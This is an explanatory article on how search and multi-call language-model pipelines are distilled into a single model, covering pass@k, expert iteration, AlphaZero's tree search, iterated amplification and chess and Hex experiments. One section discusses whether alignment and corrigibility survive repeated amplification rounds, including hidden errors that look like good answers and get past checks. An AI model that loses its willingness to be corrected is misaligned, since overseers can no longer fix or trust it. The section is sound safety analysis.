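# Distilling search and multi-call pipelines into a single model's weights

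## What a pipeline is and what it means for a model to absorb one

In work on large language models, a pipeline is a program that calls a model many times on one task, often with tools, and combines or selects the outputs. It may sample a hundred answers and keep one that passes a test, search a tree of partial solutions, or have several copies of the model debate. A model has internalised a pipeline when it can do without the pipeline what previously required it. *Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives examples that predate language models, including Samuel's 1959 checkers program and the Go program AlphaGo Zero, which both trained on the results of their own look-ahead search.

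Pipelines matter to people who test what models can do, because a test of the bare model can miss abilities that a pipeline already brings out. A bare model may also later match the score that an expensive pipeline gets this year. Building a pipeline is one form of elicitation, which is what testers call the effort to get a model to show its full ability.

### One sum, worked three ways

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single symbols. To produce each token, the computer runs the text so far through the network's layers once, which is called a forward pass. The pass yields a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and starts the next pass. The numbers inside the layers are called weights. Training adjusts them, and they normally stay fixed when the model is in use. Researchers call the model a policy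 when they treat it as a rule that assigns probabilities to moves, tokens or answers.

The expression (3 + 4) × 5 − 6 equals 29, which is 7 modulo 11 because dividing 29 by 11 leaves a remainder of 7. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) trained very small models on expressions of this kind with 10 or 20 operations. Their set-up covers all three ways of reaching an answer.

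In the pipeline, a program sends the model the expression and collects 16 candidates for the next line of working. The candidates can differ because the software draws tokens at random, according to their probabilities. A checker compares each candidate with the correct next line, 7 × 5 − 6. The program keeps one that passes and moves on. If all 16 fail, it deletes the last line it accepted, bars that line and tries the position again. The code that does all this is the scaffold, which many papers call a harness. It supplies the prompts, tools, memory and control flow around the model. The checker is a verifier, which is anything that judges a candidate answer. In programming, the verifier is usually a set of unit tests, which run the code and compare its results with the expected ones. Other verifiers include proof checkers and trained scoring models.

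In a single call, the model writes out the intermediate steps itself: 3 + 4 is 7; 7 × 5 is 35, which is 2 modulo 11; 2 − 6 is −4, which is 7 modulo 11. These steps are called a chain of thought. Each token takes a forward pass to generate, and the model can read it in every later pass, so the text serves as working memory. A chain can run to many thousands of tokens and still count as one call, because it is one continuous generation by one model. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *When LLM Meets Tree Search* that a single line of reasoning recovers poorly from an early mistake, which is the usual argument for searching over many lines.

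The remaining way is to answer with no written steps. The model reads the expression and the next token is 7. All three operations then have to happen inside the layers during one forward pass. (A longer answer, such as a whole function, takes one pass per token even when no reasoning comes before it, so "no written steps" is a looser condition than "one forward pass".)

On arithmetic problems with 20 operations, Gai and colleagues found that the pipeline stayed accurate however few intermediate steps the model's training examples contained. Without the pipeline, models trained on examples with few steps did far worse. Their accuracy jumped when the number of steps rose from 18 to 19, and from there the model alone matched the pipeline. The comparison favors the pipeline because its verifier had the correct steps, which aren't available for real problems.

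Even scaffolds that look trivial affect scores. In every comparison in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), a coding agent that had to stop and report its difficulties used more tokens than the same agent without that rule. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, the scaffolds that used more computation also scored higher, though the study does not establish that the extra computation caused the gain. Either way, a published score applies only to the combination of model, scaffold and budget that produced it.

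### Three grades of internalisation

Sang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) express the change in symbols in their survey *Beyond Pipelines*, with π as the model's policy. In a pipeline-based agent, the action is f(π), where f is logic that a programmer wrote by hand. In what they call a model-native agent, there is no f, and the agent's policy is just π. This notation doesn't specify what π produces. The output could be a command to a tool, a page of reasoning or a bare answer, and these are quite different achievements for a model.

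| Grade | What the model does | What still runs outside the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Decides when to call tools or start sub-agents | The tools, the sub-agents' separate calls, the code that carries out commands |
| Single-call reasoning | Writes out its attempts, checks and corrections in one generation | Only the software that draws tokens |
| Direct answering | Gives the answer with no written steps | Only the software that draws tokens |

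*Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (2026) reports a clear case of self-direction. The experimenters trained a model on records of several agents working together, then gave it task prompts with no workflow attached. Before training, the model delegated work to a sub-agent in 1 of 110 runs. The next version did so in 48, and the one after that in 87. The training data contained examples of this habit. In 98 of the 114 training-source records that the experimenters audited, one sub-agent picked up a code file that another had written. Training moved the decision to delegate into the weights, but sub-agents still do the delegated work, so a run that uses them still takes many calls.

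Single-call reasoning removes the sub-agents and the outside selection but leaves the written steps visible. Direct answering removes the written steps too, and Tsilivis and colleagues' formal definition of internalisation fits it best. Suppose a procedure uses a model with weights θ, perhaps many times, to produce an answer. New weights θ′ internalise the procedure if they give the same output on every input in less time. Their main example is a model that produces in one forward pass the answer it previously reached after T tokens. Matching the output on every input is a strict condition, and their own trained networks did not meet it. As training removed more of the written steps, accuracy dropped on inputs from outside the training distribution. Their definition also requires the slow and fast systems to use the same class of model, which the everyday sense of internalisation does not.

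Claims that "one model" does the job often fail to distinguish these grades. Gai and colleagues ask whether a trained model can match a pipeline "from one forward pass", but their model for competition mathematics writes out a transcript of attempts before its solution, so it is a case of single-call reasoning. The label "model-native" is applied both to OpenAI's o1, which plans in written thought, and to o3, which also calls tools. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that o3 needed no hand-built strategy at a programming olympiad, but the model could run code, and an outside rule still chose 50 submissions from 1,024 samples per problem. When comparing two such claims, it helps to know how many calls each system made, which tools it had, and who or what picked the final answer.

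### Three routes into the weights

The most direct route is to run the pipeline on many tasks, keep the good results and train a model to reproduce them. This is a form of distillation, which means training a model to reproduce the outputs of a stronger or slower system. If developers then put the improved model back into the search and repeat the cycle, the method is called expert iteration, best known from the board-game program AlphaZero.

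What the model can learn this way depends on what the records contain. A model trained on records full of calls to sub-agents learns to delegate. Gai and colleagues flattened each tree of model calls into one long text and kept only the runs that ended in a correct answer, so they were training their model to do the whole task in a single call. Tsilivis and colleagues started from records with every step written out and gradually removed the steps, to train the model to answer directly.

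Reinforcement learning is another route, and it needs no record of the pipeline. The model makes its own attempts, a verifier scores the results, and training raises the probability of the attempts that scored well. A procedure that resembles the old pipeline can emerge because it earns reward. For example, o3 came to check its own programs in a way that partly reproduced the hand-built strategy of an earlier system, o1-ioi. The same verifier can be used in a pipeline or a training run. Wei and colleagues explain that its scores guide work on only the current problem during a search, whereas in reinforcement learning they change the weights and so affect every later problem.

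In the third route, a stronger model gets the answer directly, without imitation or rediscovery. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) gives an example. It tested models on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems with unit tests. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, solved 27.7% of the problems when it had 100 tries at each. OpenAI's 12-billion-parameter Codex solved 28.8% with one try. Codex did not learn from GPT-J's samples, because OpenAI collected the code for Codex's training in May 2020, before GPT-J existed. The example isn't purely one of general strength, though, because OpenAI had trained Codex specifically on code.

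Real systems mix the routes. QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model for olympiad proofs, was trained first on proofs by a much larger model and then with reinforcement learning. Its developers still put it in a scaffold at test time, which, according to Gai and colleagues, raised its score on a proof benchmark from 40.0% to 56.9% but used about 22 times as many tokens. A model that has absorbed a lot of outside skill can therefore still gain from a new pipeline.

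### Measuring the pipeline and what the model keeps

The simplest pipeline draws k answers and hopes that one is right. If each answer is correct with probability p, and the draws are independent, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a model is right one time in ten (p = 0.1) and gets ten independent attempts (k = 10). The chance that at least one attempt is right is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 0.65, which makes the model look fairly capable.

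The formula requires independent samples, meaning fresh draws from the same model on the same prompt. It does not hold for a debate or a tree search, where later calls take earlier answers as input. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) objects to another misuse, in which evaluators count the test cases of a single submission as separate attempts.

The formula also has to be applied to each problem separately, and a benchmark's pass@k is the average of the results. Codex's average success rate on HumanEval was 28.8%, and putting p = 0.288 and k = 100 into the formula predicts a score of almost 100%. Chen and colleagues measured 70.2%, because p varies widely between problems. For three examples they print, it is 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. At p = 0.005, a hundred draws include a correct one only about 39% of the time.

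In practice p is unknown, and plugging in a noisy estimate of it biases the result downwards, because the curve flattens as p rises. Chen and colleagues instead draw n samples per problem, where n is larger than k (they used 200), count the c correct ones and compute 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of possible sets of k samples that contain no correct one.

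A bigger caveat is that pass@k is achievable only if somebody can recognise the right answer. Best-of-N samples N answers and keeps the one a verifier scores highest, so its results depend on the verifier. Chen and colleagues tested this with Codex-S, a version of Codex further trained on stand-alone functions, which solved 37.7% of problems with one sample. With 100 samples, it solved 77.5% when the benchmark's own tests were used to pick the answer. Picking the sample with the highest average log-probability per token under the model solved only 44.5%, so most of the apparent gain depended on having the tests.

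To say how much of a pipeline's improvement survives in a trained model, take three scores on the same test:

retained gain = (trained model − bare model) / (pipeline − bare model).

Suppose a model solves 40% of a set of problems alone, 60% with a pipeline around it, and 55% alone after training on the pipeline's output. The pipeline added 20 percentage points and the trained model retains 15 of them, so the retained gain is 15/20, or 0.75. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) uses a ratio of the same form for a different purpose. Its "performance gap recovered" is 0 when a strong model trained on a weak model's labels does no better than the weak model, and 1 when it does as well as a strong model trained on correct labels.

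The retained-gain ratio is easy to misuse. In the competition-mathematics experiment of Gai and colleagues, the bare model solved about 31% of problems, a pipeline with 85 calls solved 43.6%, and trained models of the same size levelled off near 36%. These three figures shouldn't be put into the formula together, because the 36% is a plateau across pipelines of many shapes, and the models trained on the deepest trees, including the 85-call one, collapsed. Model size can also distort the ratio. When the experimenters trained a 4-billion-parameter model instead of the original 1.7-billion-parameter one, it beat the pipeline. Its retained gain would be above 1, partly because a bigger model is better to begin with.

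Retained gain is meaningful only when the pipeline measurably improves on the original model, because that improvement is the divisor. Gai and colleagues also put small trees of five to seven calls around QED-Nano and found no improvement distinguishable from zero, so a retained gain computed from that result would be noise. The formula also doesn't fit a generally stronger model, which nobody trained on the pipeline, because there is no natural "trained model" to insert. The useful measure in that case is the lag, the time from when a pipeline first reaches a score to when a single model matches it on the same test.

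## Search as teacher: expert iteration, AlphaZero and iterated amplification

A model trained on a fixed pipeline's output can learn only what that pipeline produces. Expert iteration removes this limit by rebuilding the pipeline around the improved model in every round. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) introduced the method in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* and tried it on the board game Hex. DeepMind independently developed the same loop for its Go program AlphaGo Zero, then extended it to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) in AlphaZero.

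### Expert iteration, step by step

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of hexagons, and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Anthony and colleagues used a 9 × 9 board. Their apprentice is a neural network that reads a position and gives every legal move a probability in one quick evaluation. Their expert is a tree search, which explores sequences of moves from a single position and takes far longer. A round goes like this:

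1. The apprentice plays games against itself, and the program saves positions from them.
2. The expert searches from each saved position, and its result becomes the imitation target there.
3. Training fits a new apprentice to the targets.
4. The program builds a new expert, which is the same tree search guided by the new apprentice.

A search result applies only to the position the search started from. The network must generalise from many such results to positions that have not been searched.

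The simplest imitation target is the move the expert chose. Anthony and colleagues preferred to use the share of the search's 10,000 simulations that went to each move. If two moves are almost equally good, their shares are similar, so the network is penalized little for preferring the "wrong" one. The team trained one network on each kind of target, using 100,000 searched moves. The network trained on chosen moves was slightly better at predicting the expert's choice (47.0% errors against 47.7%), but the one trained on shares played better, by about 50 Elo points, which corresponds to winning roughly 57% of games. The shares also help in the next round, because the new search needs sensible probabilities even for moves the old expert rejected.

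A search works better if it can judge who is winning without playing each line to the end, so the network also needs a value target. The natural choice is the result of games between experts. Anthony and colleagues estimated they would need more than 100,000 independent samples to avoid severe overfitting, and they didn't have enough computation to play that many expert games. Instead, they had the apprentice finish the games and trained the network to predict the winners. The network therefore learned to predict results between players weaker than the ones it would guide. AlphaGo Zero's training used the results of games played with search, which are more accurate but take much more computation to produce. Its developers had roughly 100,000 times as much computation for training as Anthony and colleagues did.

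Guidance from a network improves a search far more than extra time does. A search guided by the best imitation network won 97% of its games against the same search without a network. The network made each search take twice as long, but doubling the number of simulations in the unguided search raised its win rate to only 56%.

Anthony and colleagues then compared the full expert iteration loop with REINFORCE, a form of reinforcement learning in which the network plays without search. Both methods started from the same imitation network, and neither used a value network. Over five training runs, expert iteration produced stronger networks sooner and improved steadily from round to round. Adding value estimates improved the results considerably further.

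The outside opponent was MoHex 1.0, a hand-built program from a series that had won every Computer Games Olympiad Hex tournament since 2009. The final search agent, using 10,000 simulations per move, won 75.3% of games against MoHex with the same number of simulations, 59.3% against MoHex with 100,000, and 55.6% against MoHex with four seconds per move and its parallel endgame solver. In the last two matches, MoHex took more than six times as long per move as the agent. MoHex 1.0 was not quite the best program of the day. MoHex 2.0, which the experimenters could not obtain, was about 250 Elo points stronger on a larger board.

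### Monte Carlo tree search in AlphaZero

Monte Carlo tree search grows its tree one simulation at a time. For each move a from a position s, the program stores a prior P(s, a), which is the network's probability for the move, a visit count N(s, a), and an average value Q(s, a). Each simulation starts at the current position and repeatedly takes the move with the highest

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a)),

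where the sum runs over all moves b from that position and c is a constant. Q is high for moves that have turned out well so far. The other term is high for moves that the network likes and the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks with each visit. When the simulation reaches a position outside the tree, the network evaluates it once, giving priors for its moves and a value v for the position. The program adds the position to the tree and updates the counts and averages along the path. The Hex program also played random games to the end to judge positions, but AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero rely entirely on the network.

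Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, with priors 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. After 50 simulations, the search has visited them 10, 35 and 5 times, and their average values are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.38, on a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). If c is 1, the three scores are about 0.49, 0.51 and 0.50, so the next simulation goes to B. The scores are almost level because the search always visits the move with the highest score, and each visit shrinks that move's bonus.

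C has a much better average than A but half as many visits, because the network gave it a low prior. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, explained this trade-off mathematically. They showed that the visit shares approximate the distribution y that maximises

Σ Q(s, a) · y(a) − λ · KL(P, y),

where KL measures how far y is from the prior, and λ falls as the number of simulations grows. A short search therefore stays near the network's opinion, and a long one follows its own findings. For the example, λ is about 0.13 and the exact solution is about 0.20, 0.70 and 0.10, practically the same as the visit shares.

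These shares are the policy target, usually written π. More generally, π(a) is proportional to N(s, a)^(1/τ), where a lower temperature τ concentrates the target more on the most visited move. With τ = 1, the target in the example is 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a common schedule keeps τ above zero early in training for variety, then lowers it towards zero.

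Training minimises a loss with two main parts:

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a),

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first part is the value loss. It compares the network's estimate v with the final result of the game, z, which is +1, 0 or −1. The second is the policy loss, a cross-entropy that compares the network's probabilities p with the search target π.

In the example, the policy loss is −(0.2 ln 0.6 + 0.7 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 1.18. Its minimum is about 0.80, which the network reaches by matching the target exactly. The minimum isn't zero because the target spreads probability over several moves. Training can therefore reduce the loss at this position by at most about 0.37.

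The network computes a raw score, or logit, for each move before turning the scores into probabilities. The slope of the loss with respect to each logit is p − π, which here is +0.4 for A, −0.4 for B and 0 for C. Gradient descent moves against the slope, so it lowers A's logit, raises B's and leaves C's unchanged. A step of size 1 on the logits would change the priors from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to about 0.42, 0.47 and 0.11. A real update changes weights that the network uses for every position, so the priors at this position usually shift less, and those at similar positions shift too. The next time the program searches from this position, B will start with the highest prior, and more of the simulations will check the replies to B.

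*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) trained AlphaGo Zero from random weights, with 1,600 search simulations per move. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Its self-play always used the best network so far, and a new network replaced that one only after winning at least 55% of the games in a test match. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) trained AlphaZero without the test match, updating a single network continually and running 800 simulations per move. In 100-game matches, AlphaZero lost no games to the chess program Stockfish, lost eight to the shogi program Elmo, and beat the three-day AlphaGo Zero 60–40. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero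 used both the network and search in all these matches.

### Why the loop improves

The loop is an approximate form of policy iteration, a standard method in reinforcement learning that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. Evaluation estimates how good each move is if the player follows the current policy afterwards, and improvement shifts probability towards the better moves. In AlphaGo Zero, the results of self-play games provide the evaluation and the tree search provides the improvement.

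*Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy improvement operator as one that turns any policy that isn't already optimal into one that is at least as good from every position and better from at least one. Shifting probability towards higher-valued moves meets this definition if the values are exact. In the example, the network's probabilities give an expected value of 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.38, or about 0.23, while the search target gives about 0.37. A player who used the target for this move and the old policy for the rest of the game would therefore do better on average. Making the same kind of change at each later move can only help further.

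In each round, a tree search also improves the later moves in its tree, which is more than this one-step argument requires. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) therefore describes expert iteration as approximate policy iteration with a multi-step improvement.

The approximation has several sources: the values are estimates, the network fits the targets imperfectly, and training covers only a tiny fraction of possible positions. Anthony and colleagues say that how fast the loop improves depends on how far the expert is ahead of the apprentice and how much of that lead the new apprentice captures. The second quantity is close to the retained gain defined earlier, measured over one round. But the apprentice doesn't have to capture the whole lead for the loop to keep going. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) found that AlphaZero's network did not learn an optimal policy, only one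 good enough for the search to play well.

This loop can also be applied outside board games. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) builds on it for language models, and STaR is a simpler, related method that trains a model on its own filtered answers.

### When it stalls

If the search returns the network's own probabilities, the slope p − π is zero for every move and the policy loss provides no training signal. This is the right outcome when play is already perfect, but it can also happen when the search is too short. AlphaZero's original method doesn't guarantee an improvement when the number of simulations is small, and Grill and colleagues give two reasons. After the search finds a strong line, the visit counts may take many more simulations to reflect it. Counts from a short search are also too coarse to express a good policy, since ten visits can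 only give shares in tenths.

They calculated the exact solution of the optimisation problem and used it in place of the visit shares. This performed consistently well at every simulation budget they tested, while the original method's performance fell sharply at low budgets. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) describes Gumbel AlphaZero, which instead samples a few candidate moves, divides the simulations among them, and repeatedly drops the weaker ones until one remains. The method also builds its training targets from estimated values rather than visit counts.

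A wrong value estimate is worse than a short search because it can push the policy in the wrong direction. Suppose B's true value in the example is −0.10 rather than 0.45. Moving from the prior to the target then lowers the expected result from about 0.07 to −0.01, even though the policy loss falls exactly as before. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) states that the search improves the policy only while its value estimates are accurate enough. Value training also gets less signal than policy training, since a whole game yields one result but every position in it yields a policy target. Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero tolerates value errors partly because its search averages many evaluations, so individual errors tend to cancel. Errors that the network makes in the same direction throughout a line of play would not cancel.

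The loop also can't learn from what it never tries. A move that the search doesn't visit gets a training target of zero, however good it is, so training lowers its prior and makes a visit less likely next time. To prevent this, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero add random noise to the priors at the starting position of each search, and the Hex program's selection rule guaranteed at least one visit to every move from that position. Neither measure helps with parts of the game that self-play doesn't reach. Oren and colleagues prove that if an update can change the policy only at certain positions, the best it can achieve is optimal play at those positions, given that the old policy continues everywhere else.

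Finally, the network may be unable to represent what the search finds. Silver and colleagues tested this for Go by training different networks on the same self-play games and giving each the same search. Replacing the older convolutional design with a residual one, in which shortcuts carry signals past groups of layers, added more than 600 Elo points.

Some targets are hard for a network to learn, such as the right move in Nim, a game in which players take objects from heaps. Finding that move requires calculating parity, or whether certain totals are odd or even. Changing one object can reverse the answer, so similar-looking positions give the network little guidance. *Impartial Games* (2022) reports that an AlphaZero-style program had significant trouble learning Nim, especially on larger boards, and attributes this mainly to the network's difficulty with parity rather than to the algorithm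 alone.

### Iterated amplification: a person and model copies as the expert

Unlike a game of chess or Go, a question such as which of two transit systems a city should build has no rules that settle the result, and a single person may not be able to judge the answer well enough to train a model on it. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed a version of expert iteration for such cases, which they called iterated amplification (also known as iterated distillation and amplification).

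The apprentice is a model X that answers questions. The expert is a person H who can delegate to copies of X. Given a question, H asks X sub-questions one at a time, then combines the answers. Christiano and colleagues write Amplify^H(X) for this combination of H and the copies of X. X then learns to predict the combined system's final answer directly from the original question, and H works with the improved X in the next round.

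At the start X answers at random, so the team is no better than the person alone. X first learns to answer the questions that the person can answer unaided. With those answers available, the team can manage slightly harder questions, and X learns to answer these next. X can still learn from the team even if ten copies working together do only 10% better than one. To save the person's time, a second model, H′, learns from records of the person's decisions how to split questions and combine answers, then produces most of the training data in the person's place.

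The experiments used simple algorithmic tasks, with a hand-written program instead of a person:

| Task | Question | Calls to the hand-written program |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after k repeats of the same reshuffle of 64 items? | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | What is the value of one variable in a list of 64 assignments? | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the tree that contains a given point? | 20,000 |
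| Shortest path | How many steps separate two points in a network of 64? | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do the values of all entries that match a pattern add up to? | 10,000 |

Permutation powering is the clearest example of the method. To find where an item lands after 20 reshuffles, the program uses X to find its position after 10, then uses X again to find where an item in that position lands after 10 more. Once X can answer questions about 20 reshuffles directly, the same procedure produces training targets for 40.

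Christiano and colleagues compared this with ordinary training on correct answers. Iterated amplification learned all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown and used about twice as much computation per question. Ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct examples, whereas amplification needed only the thousands of calls in the table. Amplification reduced the expert's work, but X still trained on large numbers of answers that H′ and X had produced.

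At the end of training, X answers questions directly, without asking sub-questions. Its internal method may not resemble the decomposition that produced its training data.

The tasks were much easier to set up than the problems that motivated the method. A short program could split every question correctly, and the experimenters could check every answer. As Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, the experiments don't show whether people can break down real problems this way, or whether a model could learn their messy decompositions.

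### Does alignment survive each round?

Expert iteration has an external goal, the game's result, whereas in iterated amplification the goal is implicit in which sub-questions the person asks and how they weigh the answers. Christiano and colleagues hope that X will learn this goal along with the skill. For that to work over many rounds, whenever the current X shares the person's aims, the team of the person and the copies of X must share them too, and so must the new X that learns from the team. The claim that alignment can survive repeated distillation depends on both steps. The 2018 experiments don't test them, because a question about a permutation leaves no room for conflicting aims.

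One objection is that small errors may compound. Suppose X is right 99% of the time about squares and cubes of a permutation, and each harder answer needs two correct answers from the level below. If errors are independent and nothing corrects them, accuracy drops to 98% at the next level and about 85% after four levels. Christiano and colleagues saw a mild version of this, with the team slightly less accurate at each level than X was at the level below.

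Their set-up limited the effect of X's mistakes. X kept practising easy questions throughout training, and the program could always look up correct basic facts about the problem. As X made fewer errors on easy questions, its targets for hard ones improved. The program also caught some mistakes. In the shortest-path task, it checked whether X's proposed first step was a real connection and returned a question mark if not.

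Checks of this kind don't catch an error that looks like a good answer. Asking several copies of X doesn't help much either, because they have the same weights and tend to make the same mistake. Once the team accepts such an answer, the next X learns it and every copy repeats it. Christiano conceded much of this in *Prize for probable problems*, where he invited objections to his proposal. His list of possible failures includes hard-to-control errors that amplification makes worse, and a failure to preserve corrigibility, meaning a system's willingness to let people correct it.

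Critics disagree about which step is weakest. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* mainly criticizes amplification and treats whether distillation works as a largely empirical question. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected to the whole scheme in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, which includes Christiano's replies. Yudkowsky accepts that the replies answer some individual objections, but thinks they make other difficulties worse and sees no concrete version in which all the parts work together.

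Defenders can reply that imitation gives X no reward for pursuing a different goal, although errors can accumulate without one. Fewer rounds would leave fewer chances for errors to build up, but would also limit how far X could progress beyond the person. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version with added oversight, in which the team of the person and the model inspects the model in training whenever the training target changes. This helps only if the team can recognise a bad goal or a hidden error.

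## How much of a search a network keeps: chess, Go and Hex

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero searched before every move in the matches described so far. Experimenters can measure how much the search still contributes by switching it off and testing how much weaker the network is alone. The most detailed measurements come from chess.

### ChessBench: copying Stockfish into a transformer

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tried to distil the search of Stockfish 16 into a transformer. They extracted about 530 million different positions from 10 million games that people played on Lichess. For each legal move in each position, Stockfish searched for 50 milliseconds and estimated the chance of winning after that move. The resulting dataset, ChessBench, has 15.3 billion labelled moves. Producing the labels one at a time would take about 8,864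 days.

The transformer takes a position and one candidate move, then predicts which of 128 equal bands, from 0% to 100%, contains Stockfish's estimate. The largest version has 270 million parameters. To choose a move, a separate program has to list the legal moves, run the network once for each, and play the one with the highest predicted value. The program builds no search tree, but a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so each turn takes about 30 forward passes.

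Ruoss and colleagues then held a tournament with 400 games between each pair of players. AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source recreation of AlphaZero, played both with and without their usual search.

| Player without tree search | Forward passes per move | Elo | Searching counterpart | Elo | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChessBench transformer | about 30 | 2299 | Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move (its teacher) | 2711 | 412 |
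| AlphaZero, policy network | 1 | 1777 | AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 2470 | 693 |
| AlphaZero, value network | about 30 | 1992 | AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 2470 | 478 |
| Leela, policy network | 1 | 2292 | Leela, 400 simulations | 2858 | 566 |
| Leela, value network | about 30 | 2418 | Leela, 400 simulations | 2858 | 440 |

A 412-point gap means the transformer should score about 9% of the points against its teacher, counting a draw as half a point. The gap looks much smaller on chess puzzles, where the transformer solved 95.4% and Stockfish 99.8%, but a game takes dozens of moves and one bad mistake can lose it.

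We can't calculate a retained gain from these figures. Elo has no natural zero, so dividing 2299 by 2711 is meaningless, and the tournament didn't include an untrained network to serve as the bare model. The gaps also measure different things, because Stockfish is a separate program that the transformer was trained to copy, whereas AlphaZero's and Leela's searches use the same networks they are compared with.

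The number of forward passes per move also affects playing strength. Using the value network to check every legal move, a search one move deep, made AlphaZero 215 points stronger than using its policy network alone. The same change made Leela 126 points stronger. Some of the ChessBench transformer's strength may also come from this one-move search.

Ruoss and colleagues also trained a 9-million-parameter network to predict Stockfish's best move in one pass. It was 492 points weaker than a network of the same size trained to score every move from the same games, and still 252 points weaker when both had the same number of training examples. Ruoss and colleagues mainly attribute the gap to the best move alone carrying less information than the scores, and they suspect that training on Stockfish's full distribution over moves would close most of it. Letting Stockfish search ten times longer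 for each label did not improve the puzzle accuracy of a network this size (83.3%, compared with 84.0% for the shorter searches).

### Why the rating was 2895 against people and 2299 against programs

In the best-known result from ChessBench, the largest transformer reached a rating of 2895 in 174 games of blitz (fast chess) against people on Lichess. In a separate run of 228 games, almost all against other programs, its rating was 2299. Its tournament rating is also 2299 because the experimenters fixed the tournament scale to that number.

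Elo measures strength relative to a pool of opponents. People on Lichess rarely play against programs, so the same rating can correspond to different strengths in the two pools. Ruoss and colleagues suggest two other reasons the transformer rated lower against programs. People tend to resign lost positions, while programs play on, and the transformer was bad at finishing games. Its training data gave every forced win a value of 100%, whether it took three moves or five, so the transformer could keep switching between winning plans until the game was drawn. It also made occasional tactical blunders, which programs exploit more reliably. Chess masters who reviewed the games found that in most of its losses to programs, a single blunder decided the game. The researchers did not measure how much each cause contributed.

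The ratings of 2895 and 2711 therefore don't show that the student had overtaken its teacher. The Lichess games also involved some search. When the transformer gave its top five moves a winning chance above 99% and Stockfish confirmed this, the program played the one Stockfish rated highest.

The label "grandmaster" is also doubtful. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid it because nobody has tested these networks in slow games and because online ratings run well above those from in-person games. There is little evidence from games against people outside Lichess. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that a later Leela network won all five of its games against a player rated above 2100.

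### Go, and newer chess networks

In Go, AlphaGo Zero was far weaker without search. Silver and colleagues trained a larger version for 40 days and rated it at 5,185 Elo with five seconds of search per move. Its network alone, playing whichever move it gave the highest probability, was rated 3,055. Elo gaps in Go and chess aren't strictly comparable, but a player 2,130 points behind would almost never win.

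Even so, the network alone, with a single forward pass per move, nearly matched a full system from about two years earlier. That system, AlphaGo Fan, had used search to beat the European champion in October 2015, and it was rated 3,144 in the same tournament. The new program with search was some 2,000 points ahead of both.

Chess networks that use one pass per move have also improved. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) gave each of the 64 squares its own token and changed how the network represents the relations between squares. Their model reached a rating of 2347 in one pass, using about a thirtieth of the ChessBench transformer's computation per move. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) improved the design further and trained a 191-million-parameter model on Leela's games against itself, in which the search examined 600 positions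 per move. It reached 2374 in one pass and 2466 when it evaluated every legal move. Both papers set the ChessBench transformer's rating at 2299, so the ratings are roughly comparable, although the 2026 figures have a margin of error of nearly 40 points.

An older convolutional Leela network of similar size reached 2096 in one pass, 278 points less than the new one. In the full engine, replacing the old network with the new one added a little over 100 points. The conditions were different, but search seems to have been making up for some of the older network's mistakes. Better networks may therefore narrow the gap between play with and without search, but not close it. *CHSM8* (October 2026) still describes engines with search as far stronger than any model without it.

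### Trading search for training in Hex

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much extra training it would take to replace search in Hex. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style agents of different sizes on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 and saved 2,800 snapshots. He then tested some of the 9 × 9 snapshots with searches of 1 to 512 positions per move.

For a given playing strength, ten times as much computation in training replaced about 15 times as much in search. In symbols,

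search compute ∝ (training compute)^−1.18,

because 10^1.18 is about 15. A hundredfold increase in training would therefore cut the search by a factor of about 225. The trade ends when the search examines only one position, since at that point the network is playing alone.

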